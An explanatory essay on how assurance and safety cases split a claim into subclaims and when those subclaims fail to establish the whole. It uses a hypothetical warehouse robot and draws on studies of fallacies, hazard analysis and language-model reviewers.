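# Decomposition steps in assurance arguments, and when the parts fail to prove the whole

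## Assurance cases and the decomposition step

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose stated property is safety, and security and dependability cases follow the same pattern. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) covers their use in medicine, nuclear power, cars, rail, aviation, oil and gas, and defence. It comes from a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of safety engineers.

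No single test can settle a claim as broad as "this signalling system is safe". The author of an assurance case therefore replaces it with several smaller claims, replaces those in turn, and stops when each remaining claim is small enough for a test report or an analysis to support. Each decomposition step replaces one claim, the parent claim, with several subclaims, one for each item on a list. The items may be the parts of a machine, the things that could go wrong with it, the stages of its life or the qualities it needs. The step works only if the subclaims together are enough to establish the parent claim, so a case can fail even when every subclaim is true.

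### From rule books to arguments

Assurance did not always involve an argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes early methods in which investigators studied accidents, authorities turned the lessons into required practice, and builders gave assurance by documenting that they had followed it. This approach works well for building codes but less well for a machine unlike its predecessors, which may fail in ways that no past accident has shown.

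Later guidelines moved from prescribing methods to prescribing results. DO-178C, which governs software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but doesn't explicitly say why meeting them is enough. Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind one part of it, the review of a program's high-level requirements. He interprets the review's purpose as showing that these requirements correctly represent the requirements on the whole system. Two subclaims would establish this: that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and that the software requirements contain nothing extraneous. He found objectives that match both, and five more with no stated purpose. He interprets some of these five as grounds for confidence in the review, since reviewers are more likely to have done the two main checks properly if, for instance,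 the requirements are verifiable.

DO-178C has a good record with familiar systems. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented. But this record is weak evidence about unfamiliar systems, and without a written argument nobody can easily tell which objectives a new technique may replace. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the demand for an explicit argument in safety cases to the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to structure the argument itself as a set of linked claims supported by evidence.

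### Who writes a case and who judges it

The system's developer usually writes the assurance case. SCSC intends it for the firms that will integrate or operate the system, the certification bodies, auditors and regulators who assess it, and the people it may affect, including members of the public. These readers use the case to decide whether to accept a design concept, deploy the system or make a change, and when to retire the system, so the author has to keep the case up to date for as long as the system runs.

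Who gives final approval depends on the contract and the law. ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard on the subject, calls this role the approval authority. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which defines the standard's terms, the authority is often the buyer when there are only two parties, and may be a government body or its agent in a regulated industry. When one firm develops a product by itself and sells it off the shelf, a buyer may reasonably ask how independent the approver was.

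An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the people who build the case want it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against this bias, but note that they usually take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the author has chosen the lists of items the argument covers, and a reviewer who goes through the boxes one by one will check the listed items rather than look for missing ones.

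### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot carries goods through a warehouse hall where people also work. It has a person detector (software trained on images), a planner that decides where the robot goes and when it stops, and a brake. The top claim of its safety case is that the robot does not strike a person standing in the hall.

The robot travels at 2 m/s and detects a person at a distance of 4 m. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 2 × 0.5 = 1 m. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* requires *v*²/(2*a*), here 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m. The robot therefore stops 2 m after detection, with 2 m to spare.

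ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property, with limits on the property's value, on the time and conditions for which the statement holds, and on the remaining uncertainty. The claim about the robot has a property (contact with a person) and some conditions (the person is standing, the place is the hall), so it doesn't cover a person walking towards the robot. It has no time limit or figure for uncertainty yet. "Never, in ten years of use" and "with a probability below one in a thousand in any year" are different claims, and the evidence for one may not be enough for the other.

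The case branches below the top claim. An argument step links the top claim to its subclaims, further steps link those to smaller ones, and each branch ends in items of evidence. One branch of the robot's case might run from the top claim to "the brake slows the loaded robot at 2 m/s² or more", and then to a report of braking trials. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the standard on the structure of a case, an evidence item consists of the document or data together with its scope, its uncertainty (including how credible its source is) and the assumptions behind it. If part of the hall has a painted floor, the scope of trials on dry concrete does not cover the whole hall.

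People call the result a tree, though strictly it isn't one, since one trial report can support two claims on different branches. It must not contain a loop, in which a claim ends up supporting itself.

### Two notations and one standard

Engineers draw these trees in two main notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which credits the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue as a major influence. Rushby finds the notations much alike, apart from the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. He sees a larger difference in how people use them, with CAE authors putting more weight on the written justification for each step and GSN authors on the structure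 of the diagram. ISO/IEC 15026 supplies only terms and a structure, without prescribing diagrams.

The same things therefore go by several names. These are the closest matches:

| What it is | CAE | GSN | ISO/IEC 15026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement to support | claim | goal | claim, or conclusion |
| The smaller statements offered in support | subclaims | supporting goals, or sub-goals | premises |
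| The step that joins them | argument | strategy | inference |
| The pointer to test results, analyses and the like | evidence | solution | evidence item |
| Definitions and background | notes within the claim | context | context |

The most confusing term is "argument", which means a single step in CAE but the whole tree to nearly everyone else. Bloomfield and Rushby otherwise keep to CAE's terms, but they call the single step an "argument step" and the whole tree an "argument".

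In both notations, the box that explains a step is optional. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets an author omit it where the approach is simple or the audience knows it well, though Adelard considers it good practice to include it. In GSN, a goal with two sub-goals means the same with or without a strategy between them. Either way, the author asserts that the sub-goals, if true, are sufficient for the goal. SCSC acknowledges that drawing the lines does not make this assertion true, and leaves the reader to judge whether it is. A safety case can therefore include a decomposition without explaining why it uses those parts and no others.

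A step that decomposes a claim over a list usually needs an extra statement about the list, such as that it leaves nothing out. In one example in the GSN standard, the author argues for safety by the elimination of all hazards and attaches to that strategy the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. GSN defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby put the same kind of statement in a side-claim, which needs evidence like any other claim. This difference matters more for decomposition than the difference in names. A GSN author can also write the statement as a goal and support it, but if it is left as an assumption, the whole step depends on it without any evidence that it is true.

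### Five kinds of step

For a long time authors could join claims in whatever way seemed persuasive. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, set out to standardise the joints. They analysed the structure of real cases and derived from it a small set of reusable blocks, each a template for one step. There are five:

- Decomposition replaces a claim with several, one for each item on a list: the detector, the planner and the brake each do what the robot needs of them.
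- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that can stand in for it: a robot of the same model brakes well enough on a test track, so this one does in the hall.
- Concretion puts a precise claim in place of a vague one: "safe around people" becomes "does not strike a person standing in the hall".
- Calculation works out one value from others: speed, reaction time and deceleration give a stopping distance of 2 m.
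- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to the record behind it: the report shows that the robot slowed at 2 m/s² or more in every trial.

Evidence incorporation and substitution are often used together. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the claim directly above the evidence covers only what the testers measured, and a substitution above that leads to a claim about what the measurement means. The trial report covers only certain runs on a certain floor. A reader may accept it and still doubt the further claim that the robot will brake as hard in the hall next year.

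All five blocks look much the same on a diagram, with a box on top and one or more boxes below, but they fail in different ways, so a reviewer who mistakes one block for another will look for the wrong fault. A substitution fails if the stand-in differs from the real thing in a way that matters, as when the test robot had new brake pads. Concretion fails when the precise claim covers less than people meant by the vague one. "Safe around people", for example, surely included people who walk. A decomposition can fail even when its claims are precise and it uses no stand-ins, because the list omits an item or because the items affect one another.

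The blocks come from cases that people had written, so they are a fair guide to what authors do, but they don't show whether authors do it well. Bloomfield and Rushby claim two practical benefits of having so few blocks: authors face fewer bewildering choices, and a template with its conditions already written down prevents many mistakes.

### Four ways to split the claim

An author who decomposes a claim still has to choose a list of parts. Rushby mentions component, property, environment and configuration among the many forms in the CAE method. He also gives an example that uses none of these, in which an aircraft element is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. He adds that this argument must assume the aircraft has no other mode. Four kinds of list cover most of what an author would want for the robot.

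| Split by | The list | Subclaims for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The parts of the system | The detector reports a standing person at 4 m; the planner turns the report into braking within 0.5 s; the brake slows the robot at 2 m/s² |
| Hazard | The things that could lead to a strike | Dim light does not lead to a strike; nor does a wet floor; nor does a load that blocks the sensor's view |
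| Phase | The stages of the robot's life | The design is safe; the installers set the robot up as designed; staff operate and maintain it so that it stays safe |
| Attribute | The qualities that the claim depends on | Detection is accurate; the response is timely; the stopping function is available whenever the robot moves; outsiders cannot tamper with it |

An author can nest these splits, for example by dividing the top claim by hazard and then arguing about the wet floor component by component. The choice of split affects what a reader is likely to notice. The wet floor has its own line in the hazard split, but the component split includes it only implicitly, in the claim that the brake "slows the robot at 2 m/s²", so a reader has to ask on which floors the brake can do that. A worn brake pad is easier to notice under maintenance than under design.

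The rows also differ in how their subclaims combine. In the component row, a formula combines 4 m, 0.5 s and 2 m/s² with the speed of 2 m/s to show that the robot stops with 2 m to spare, provided nothing else affects the stop. The other three rows have no such formula. For example, the subclaims for "dim light", "wet floor" and "blocked view" establish "does not strike a person" only if someone also shows that a strike could happen in no other way, and that the robot copes when the light is dim and the floor is wet at once.

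## When the subclaims are enough to prove the parent claim

Subclaims are enough when they entail the parent claim, meaning that it cannot be false while they are all true. They seldom manage this alone, so the author adds a side-claim, which states why they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the condition as a formula:

(side-claim and subclaim 1 and … and subclaim *n*) implies parent claim

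Here, "implies" means that the formula is false only if everything on the left is true and the parent claim is false. Logically, then, the side-claim is just one more statement that has to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it apart because the subclaims describe the robot, while the side-claim justifies how the author divided the problem, and they want reviewers to look at that separately.

### Two jobs for the side-claim

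The side-claim must establish that the list of items is complete and that the claim holds for the whole if it holds for every item. A step can fail to meet one of these requirements even when it meets the other.

Suppose the parent claim is that the brake slows the robot at 2 m/s² or more everywhere in the hall, and the author splits it by floor surface into dry, painted and wet concrete. The three subclaims prove the parent claim if those surfaces cover the whole floor, because the parent is a claim about every patch of floor. But if there is also a steel ramp by the loading door, the robot may slide on the ramp even though all three subclaims are true.

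Timing is different because delays add up. The robot detects a person at 4 m and needs 1 m to brake, so at 2 m/s it has to start braking in less than 1.5 s. Suppose the author lists every device in the chain (detector, planner and brake) and shows that each one responds within 1 s. The list is complete and each device responds in less than 1.5 s, but this does not prove that the whole chain does. Three devices that take 1 s each take 3 s together, and in that time the robot travels 6 m.

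For claims like the one about the floor, there is a proof. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, consider a parent claim that every member of a set *S* has some property. The author lists smaller sets *X*₁ to *X*ₙ and claims the property for all members of each. The step works if

*S* ⊆ *X*₁ ∪ … ∪ *X*ₙ

that is, if every member of *S* belongs to at least one listed set. To see why, pick any patch of floor in the hall. It belongs to some listed surface, the subclaim about that surface covers it, and so the brake works there. Since the patch could have been any patch, the brake works everywhere. The listed sets may overlap, as wet and painted floors do, without harming the argument, though Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that some other steps do need a list without overlaps.

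The direction of the inclusion matters. An earlier paper by the same team, *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024), prints it in reverse, requiring the listed sets to lie inside *S*. Read literally, that condition would accept a list whose only item is dry concrete.

### Looking for a counterexample

The definition of entailment provides a test, which is to try to describe a world where every subclaim is true and the parent claim is false. If there is even one such world, however unlikely, the subclaims do not entail the parent claim. The likelihood of that world affects only how concerning the gap is.

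Take the component split of the robot's top claim, with its subclaims about the detector (4 m), the planner (0.5 s) and the brake (2 m/s²). In each of these worlds all three are true, and the robot still strikes a person standing in the hall:

- The robot is going too fast. At 4 m/s it covers 2 m during the reaction time and 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m while braking, which makes 6 m. No subclaim limits the speed, and anything above about 3.1 m/s is too fast.
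- The report arrives late. The planner reacts within 0.5 s of receiving it, but a wireless link takes 1.5 s to deliver it. The robot travels 3 m before the planner knows anything, then 1 m while the planner reacts and 1 m while braking.
- The robot sets off again. It stops 2 m short of the person, as intended. At that distance the camera sees only a pair of legs, which the detector doesn't recognise, so the planner treats the way as clear.

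If worn brake pads mean the robot slows at only 1 m/s², the third subclaim is false. This case is therefore a reason to question the braking trials, and not a counterexample to the decomposition. The late report is a counterexample only if the planner's 0.5 s starts when the planner receives the report. If it starts when the detector sends the report, a slow link makes the planner's subclaim false. The test helps expose vague wording like this, which a reviewer could easily miss.

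Each counterexample also suggests a claim that would rule it out: the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, the link delivers every report within 0.1 s, and the robot stays put until the person has left its path. The reviewer adds these claims and looks for counterexamples to the longer list. Failing to find one proves little, since the reviewer may not have thought of it. Nobody has a set *S* of all the things that could go wrong in a warehouse, so the reviewer can't settle the matter with a proof like the one for floor surfaces.

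The test also passes any step whose subclaims contradict each other. Suppose one subclaim is that the brake always slows the robot at 2 m/s² or more, and another is that the robot never slows at more than 1.5 m/s², so that its load stays in place. No world makes both true, so no world can be a counterexample. Contradictory subclaims entail every claim, including both that the robot never strikes anyone and that it always does.

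Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, partly by breaking goals into subgoals. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) requires the subgoals to entail the goal and adds two conditions. The subgoals must be consistent with one another and with what is known about the setting, and they must be minimal, so that removing any one of them breaks the entailment.

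An assurance case needs consistency just as much, and a reviewer can check it by first describing one world in which all the subclaims are true. Minimality matters less, and an author may include a second line of support on purpose. Adding an irrelevant subclaim such as "the robot is yellow" can't make a good step bad, but it wastes the reader's time and can make weak support look stronger than it is.

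### Marking a doubtful step

An author can satisfy the formula trivially by adding the side-claim "these subclaims are sufficient", which makes the step deductive whatever the subclaims are. For example, "the robot is yellow" and "if the robot is yellow, it does not strike a person" together entail that the robot does not strike a person. Logicians call such an argument valid, but it is sound only if its premises are also true, and all the doubt here is in the second premise, which gives a reviewer nothing to investigate. A better side-claim would be that no other device lies between the camera and the wheels and that the delays total less than 1.5 s, because an engineer can check both.

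Bloomfield and Rushby allow a nearly empty side-claim as a placeholder while the system is under development. It reads "something missing here" and has no evidence under it, as a reminder to the author that the step is unfinished.

In their later work, they offer three ways to mark a doubtful step and advise authors to choose one. The quickest is to label the step inductive, meaning that the subclaims make the parent claim more likely without entailing it. Readers can then see that the step is doubtful, but not why. The second is to add a "possibly missing" subclaim and leave it unsupported until someone removes it or works out what it should be, for instance "the link delivers every report within 0.1 s". The third is to attach a defeater, which is a recorded, specific reason to doubt a claim or a step, such as "no subclaim covers the wireless link".

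Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens to a defeater after that. It may begin as a vague doubt ("I think there is something wrong here") that someone later makes specific. While it is open, their software treats the claim it targets, and everything that depends on that claim, as unsupported, so the author can't close the case. Someone then investigates and records the findings in a separate small argument. If the defeater is right, the author changes the argument or the engineers change the system, unless the people responsible judge the risk small enough to accept. If it is wrong, it can stay on file for the next reviewer who has the same doubt.

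The defeater about the link is valid because no subclaim covers the link's delay. If trials show that the link takes at most 0.1 s, the robot travels at most 0.2 m further and still has at least 1.8 m to spare, so adding a subclaim about the delay is enough. If the link takes 1.5 s, the robot travels 3 m further, which is more than the 2 m it had to spare, so the robot itself has to change.

A long record of dismissed defeaters can look like diligence, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that an author could pad it with trivial variations. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each defeater. The rationale matters most for dismissed defeaters, because without it a later reviewer can't tell whether the dismissal was reasonable.

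### Should every step be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby think the subclaims should prove the parent claim wherever possible. If they only "strongly suggest" it, they argue, then either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. They want to read the whole case as an informal proof in ordinary language, with premises and a conclusion that are plausible rather than certain. The philosopher Govier coined the name for this approach, natural language deductivism, as a criticism, because everyday arguments don't really work this way. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assurance case isn't an everyday argument. They also consider the approach practical, because the hard reasoning, such as proving an algorithm correct, happens outside the case, which uses only the result.

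Where evidence enters the case, Bloomfield and Rushby require it to be weighty enough to justify accepting a claim, and they require deduction in the steps above. Evidence never entails a claim about the future. Two hundred braking trials without a failure, for example, do not entail that the next one will succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept some doubts openly. Engineers may have good reasons to think that a system that survives two faults is sufficient for any expected mission, even though a third fault could still occur.

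Other researchers see assurance arguments as inductive by nature, always open to a doubt nobody has thought of yet. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein say people have no agreed way to explain how much confidence a case deserves, and argue that confidence grows as people eliminate reasons for doubt. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the "absence of doubt" and asks the argument's author to identify every source of doubt in it and show why some no longer apply.

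This approach still requires a complete list. If engineers think of three ways the robot might strike someone and eliminate all three, the robot is safe only if there is no fourth. If the list of doubts is complete, eliminating all of them entails the claim, so the argument is deductive after all. Bloomfield and colleagues can therefore fit eliminative arguments into their framework. An engineer attaches a defeater that is the exact negation of the claim ("the robot strikes a person standing in the hall") and refutes every way it could be true.

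The two camps are closer than their labels suggest, since neither can be certain that a list of hazards is complete. For a split by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence makes completeness more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Insisting on a deductive step therefore moves the uncertainty out of the step and into the side-claim. This seems worth doing for decompositions, because a person could usually name what is missing, and a written side-claim gives people a reason to look for it. Moving the uncertainty doesn't make the top claim any more certain, though, and calling the result a proof may lead readers to think that it does.

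### Checking a step by computer

If a step is deductive, an author can write it in formal logic and have a computer check it. Murphy and colleagues give a small example about a labelled transition system, a diagram of states joined by arrows, with each arrow named after an event. "*a* precedes *b*" means *b* never happens unless *a* has happened first. The parent claim is "*a* precedes *b*", and the subclaims are "*a* precedes *c*" and "*c* precedes *b*".

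Suppose *b* happens. Since *c* precedes *b*, *c* must have happened earlier, and since *a* precedes *c*, *a* must have happened earlier still. So *a* happened before *b*. This reasoning holds for any system and any three events, and a proof assistant such as Lean, which the team used to formalise its theory, can check every line of the proof.

For the robot, let *a* be the detector reporting a person, *c* the planner ordering the robot to brake, and *b* the brake engaging. The step then proves that the brake never engages until the detector has reported somebody. This is correct but doesn't ensure anyone's safety, because it would also be true of a robot whose brake never engaged, and a single report in the morning would satisfy it for the rest of the day.

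Safety needs a claim in the other direction, that every report leads to braking. Murphy and colleagues formalise a claim of this type, that whenever an alarm occurs, the system eventually reaches a safe state. This claim sets no deadline, so a robot that brakes an hour later would meet it. People have to decide whether a conclusion is the one they need, even when the computer has confirmed that it follows. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who similarly says that mathematics can show at most that a program satisfies its formal specification, and that whether the specification is useful is not a mathematical question.

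When an argument relies on a model, a claim about the physical device needs a subclaim that the model behaves as the device does. Murphy and colleagues support the alarm claim with three subclaims: the formula correctly captures the property, the checking program found no violations, and a successful result from that program can be trusted. The computer's output supports the second, and expert opinion supports the other two. Together they are enough to prove a claim about the model, but not one about a physical device. A similar example in *PLACIDUS* includes the missing subclaim but leaves it undeveloped. If the model of the robot omits the wireless link, the proof is still correct, but the real robot still brakes too late.

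Formal checking of a whole case has the same limit. Murphy and colleagues prove that the top claim follows if every step is sound and every item of evidence is adequate for its claim, but they assume that a person or tool can already decide whether the evidence is adequate. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) places proofs inside a larger argument in which people still have to eliminate doubts about claims, evidence and inferences.

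Engineers can sometimes prove that source code matches a formal specification, but Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, questions whether formalising the assurance argument would improve it, or improve it enough to justify the cost. Formalising it might even do harm, since only people who can read formal logic could then follow the argument.

There are partial replies to this. Murphy and colleagues reduce the effort by proving a template once and reusing it, so one proof about covering a set applies to every claim of that form. They also let engineers leave some properties in plain English, which weakens the guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby write the claims in ordinary language, so their readers don't need to know formal logic. But Graydon's main question is about benefits, and the answer depends partly on what kinds of mistake people make in real cases.

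### Fallacies in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for such mistakes in three safety arguments. They chose these from eight publicly available ones they had found, because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. The three arguments covered a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, a Swiss store for radioactive waste, and European airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

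| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation of aircraft | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 pages | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(Reviewer A marked a third fallacy in the waste case, but the two later agreed that the reasoning there was fine.)

The whole-airspace case contained a clear decomposition failure, which both reviewers caught. One of its arguments divided the claim that the airspace is safe by region, but did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. The system as a whole could therefore break the rules even if every region followed them. The researchers call this fallacious composition, which means inferring a property of a system from its components without considering how they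 interact.

Otherwise, the two reviewers seldom agreed. Of the 45 fallacies in the table, both marked only eight. In the vertical separation case, each found two instances of ambiguous language, but none matched. Part of the difference is less worrying, because one faulty inference kept recurring in that case, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times while reviewer B marked it throughout. Even so, a second reader clearly found fallacies that the first had missed.

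Irrelevant support was the most common fault in the vertical separation case. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training was validly designed. Only one of its four premises was relevant to the claim. The other three were merely that parts of the training programme had been specified.

This evidence is limited because it covers only three cases, which the researchers did not choose at random, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. The study examined the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so it doesn't show that any of these fallacies concealed a real danger. It does give Graydon's doubts some support, because none of the faults in the tallies was the sort of formal logic error that a proof checker would catch in an otherwise sensible argument. However, making the regional step deductive would have required a side-claim that safety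 carries over from the regions to the whole airspace, and it is hard to write that claim without thinking about handovers.

### Language models as reviewers

Because human reviewers are expensive and miss things, researchers have tried to automate part of the review. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt, and interest has since turned to large language models. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) investigates whether any science supports the "buzz" about using them for certification.

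In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases against four criteria, such as whether the argument was well formed and whether it withstood criticism. They used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. In each review, the model scored the case from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely incorrect) and suggested improvements.

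The average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models' scores for individual cases did not agree. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Kappa was negative in nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt style and never rose above 0.15.

Some of the comments were useful. DeepSeek-R1 flagged an unsupported claim in the case for a pain-relief pump, which said that "overinfusion" was mitigated. But the models also referred to nonexistent parts of a case, and failed to list all the duplicate labels when the researchers told them to. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

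The study does not settle how well models find missing subclaims, which is the main question for decomposition. Unlike an unsupported claim, a missing subclaim does not appear on the page, and the researchers had no answer key listing the flaws in each case. A member of the team rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, but those ratings don't measure how many real gaps the models found. All four models date from May 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. A better test would remove a subclaim from a sound argument and record how often human or model reviewers noticed.

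Language models may be better suited to suggesting counterexamples than to approving steps. An engineer can usually check in minutes whether a suggested situation makes every subclaim true and the parent claim false, so a wrong suggestion wastes little time, whereas a wrong approval could leave a gap in the case for years. Engineers may then have a large number of suggestions to sort, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) aims to automate that as well.

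## Splitting by hazard

To split a claim by hazard, an author first needs a list of hazards from a hazard analysis. A team that knows the system examines it and records each condition that could lead to harm. The author then writes one claim per hazard, stating that the hazard is under control, and supports each claim with evidence such as braking trials on a wet floor.

The list must cover every hazard and every combination of hazards for these claims to prove that the robot does not strike a standing person. Combinations are easy to overlook because the diagram has boxes only for individual hazards.

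### Two hazards at once

Suppose the robot's list includes excessive speed (3 m/s instead of 2 m/s) and a wet floor, on which the robot slows at only 0.8 m/s². Engineers test each hazard with everything else normal. They consider a hazard controlled if the robot stops within 4 m, the distance at which it detects a person.

| Speed and floor | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
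|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 3 m/s, dry | 1.5 m | 2.25 m | 3.75 m |
| 2 m/s, wet | 1 m | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 3 m/s, wet | 1.5 m | 5.6 m | 7.1 m |

The robot passes both tests, but it hits the person when it is going too fast on a wet floor. It has 2.5 m left to brake, so it arrives at √(3² − 2 × 0.8 × 2.5) ≈ 2.2 m/s, faster than it normally travels. Adding up the separate effects would have shown the engineers the danger but understated it. Speed adds 1.75 m to the normal 2 m and the wet floor adds 1.5 m, for a total of 5.25 m. The true distance is nearly 2 m longer, because the extra speed adds more stopping distance on a wet floor than on a dry one.

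The author could make the subclaim stricter by writing "a wet floor does not lead to a strike at any speed the robot can reach". This covers the pair if the engineers also run wet-floor trials at 3 m/s. But a wet floor could also coincide with other conditions, such as dim light or a heavy load. If the author instead writes "whatever else is happening", the subclaim covers every combination that includes a wet floor, but it is then nearly as hard to prove as the parent claim.

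### Choosing which combinations to examine

Twenty hazards form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations of all sizes. No team can test them all, so analysts need rules for discarding most. Nuclear engineers have worked particularly hard on such rules, because a storm can cause several problems at a power station at once.

Helander (2017), in *Identification and Analysis of External Event Combinations for Hanhikivi 1 PRA*, describes the process for a plant then planned on the Finnish coast. Helander started with 22 external events and set aside earthquakes and geomagnetic currents as independent of the rest, which left 20 events, or 190 pairs. Some pairs were impossible or nearly so, because the events happen in different seasons or need opposite conditions. Very hot air, for example, needs dry weather, while tornadoes nearly always come with rain. Helander also dropped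 pairs in which the second event would do no further damage, then checked whether the events in each remaining pair had a common origin or whether one could cause or worsen the other.

Thirty pairs remained. Helander estimated how likely each was and generally discarded those below one in 100 million per year, which left ten. Adding a third event connected to both members of a pair produced three triples, all including strong wind and snow.

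The most detailed estimate is for strong wind together with algae, which can block the plant's seawater intake. Gusts above 30 m/s have a probability of 0.03 per year. About half of the strongest winds occur when the sea is free of ice, about 60% blow in a direction that would carry algae to the plant, and Helander cautiously assumed that half of those would bring a large amount. This gives 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0045 per year, or about once in 220 years. Heavy algae have a probability of 0.0105 per year. If algae were independent of wind, the probability of both in the same year would be 0.03 × 0.0105 ≈ 0.0003, and the probability of both on the same day would be much lower. Treating the two events as independent would therefore underestimate the probability of the pair by a factor of at least 14.

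Two of these rules would be risky in the warehouse. Discarding unrelated pairs makes sense when each event is rare, but wet floors and excessive speed may be common. If each independently affects one trip in 50, both affect one trip in 2,500, and a robot that makes 500 trips a day would meet that combination about every five days. The rule about similar effects is also a problem, since a wet floor and excessive speed are dangerous together because both lengthen the stopping distance. Helander makes an exception for pairs whose combined effect is much greater than that of one event, but an analyst has to work out the combined effect to know when the exception applies.

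Grouping similar hazards also reduces the work. Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, put 25 hazards to Japanese nuclear plants into 16 groups, which cuts the number of pairs from 300 to 120. They keep some hazards that would be unimportant alone. For example, a chemical release near the site may not threaten the reactor, but it could stop operators from reaching equipment that another hazard has damaged. They also consider hazards that occur at different times, if the effects of one remain when the next arrives. A warehouse team that removed every hazard that looked harmless alone before considering pairs would miss such combinations. A broken warning horn doesn't injure anyone by itself, but it matters more when the brake is weak and a person needs to step aside.

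Analysts can also choose combinations by location. The Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* describes a British method in which analysts examine how equipment is installed and how each part and its surroundings might affect each other. This can reveal a dangerous pair that a diagram of the system's functions would not show, such as a fuel pipe next to a hot air duct.

### How complete are hazard lists?

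All of these methods start from a list of single hazards, and nobody has a perfect list to check it against. But researchers can have two teams analyse the same system and compare their lists. If both lists are nearly complete, they should be nearly the same.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, did this for a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the steps of the work and asks questions such as "what if the patient list was not obtained?" The other spent six hours, including lunch, on Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), asking how each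 step could fail and rating each failure for likelihood and severity.

| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other group's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other group's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other group's list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes listed as a single risk what the other listed as two.)

Even counting partial matches, each group found less than half of the other's risks. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The SWIFT group partially matched five of these and missed the other seven.

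The groups differed in their members, method and time, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most. But method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an earlier test by Shebl and colleagues, which Potts and colleagues describe, two groups used the same method on the same process and mapped it similarly, yet they had only a few risks in common. Experienced analysts might do better than the participants in London. None of those participants had used these methods before, and nine of the ten said the process needed more time. Still, health services do ask people like them to do such analyses. Evidence that a team diligently followed an accepted method, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using to support completeness, is therefore weak.

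In most cases nobody makes a second list of hazards. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 49 of which used a single method.

### Estimating what is missing

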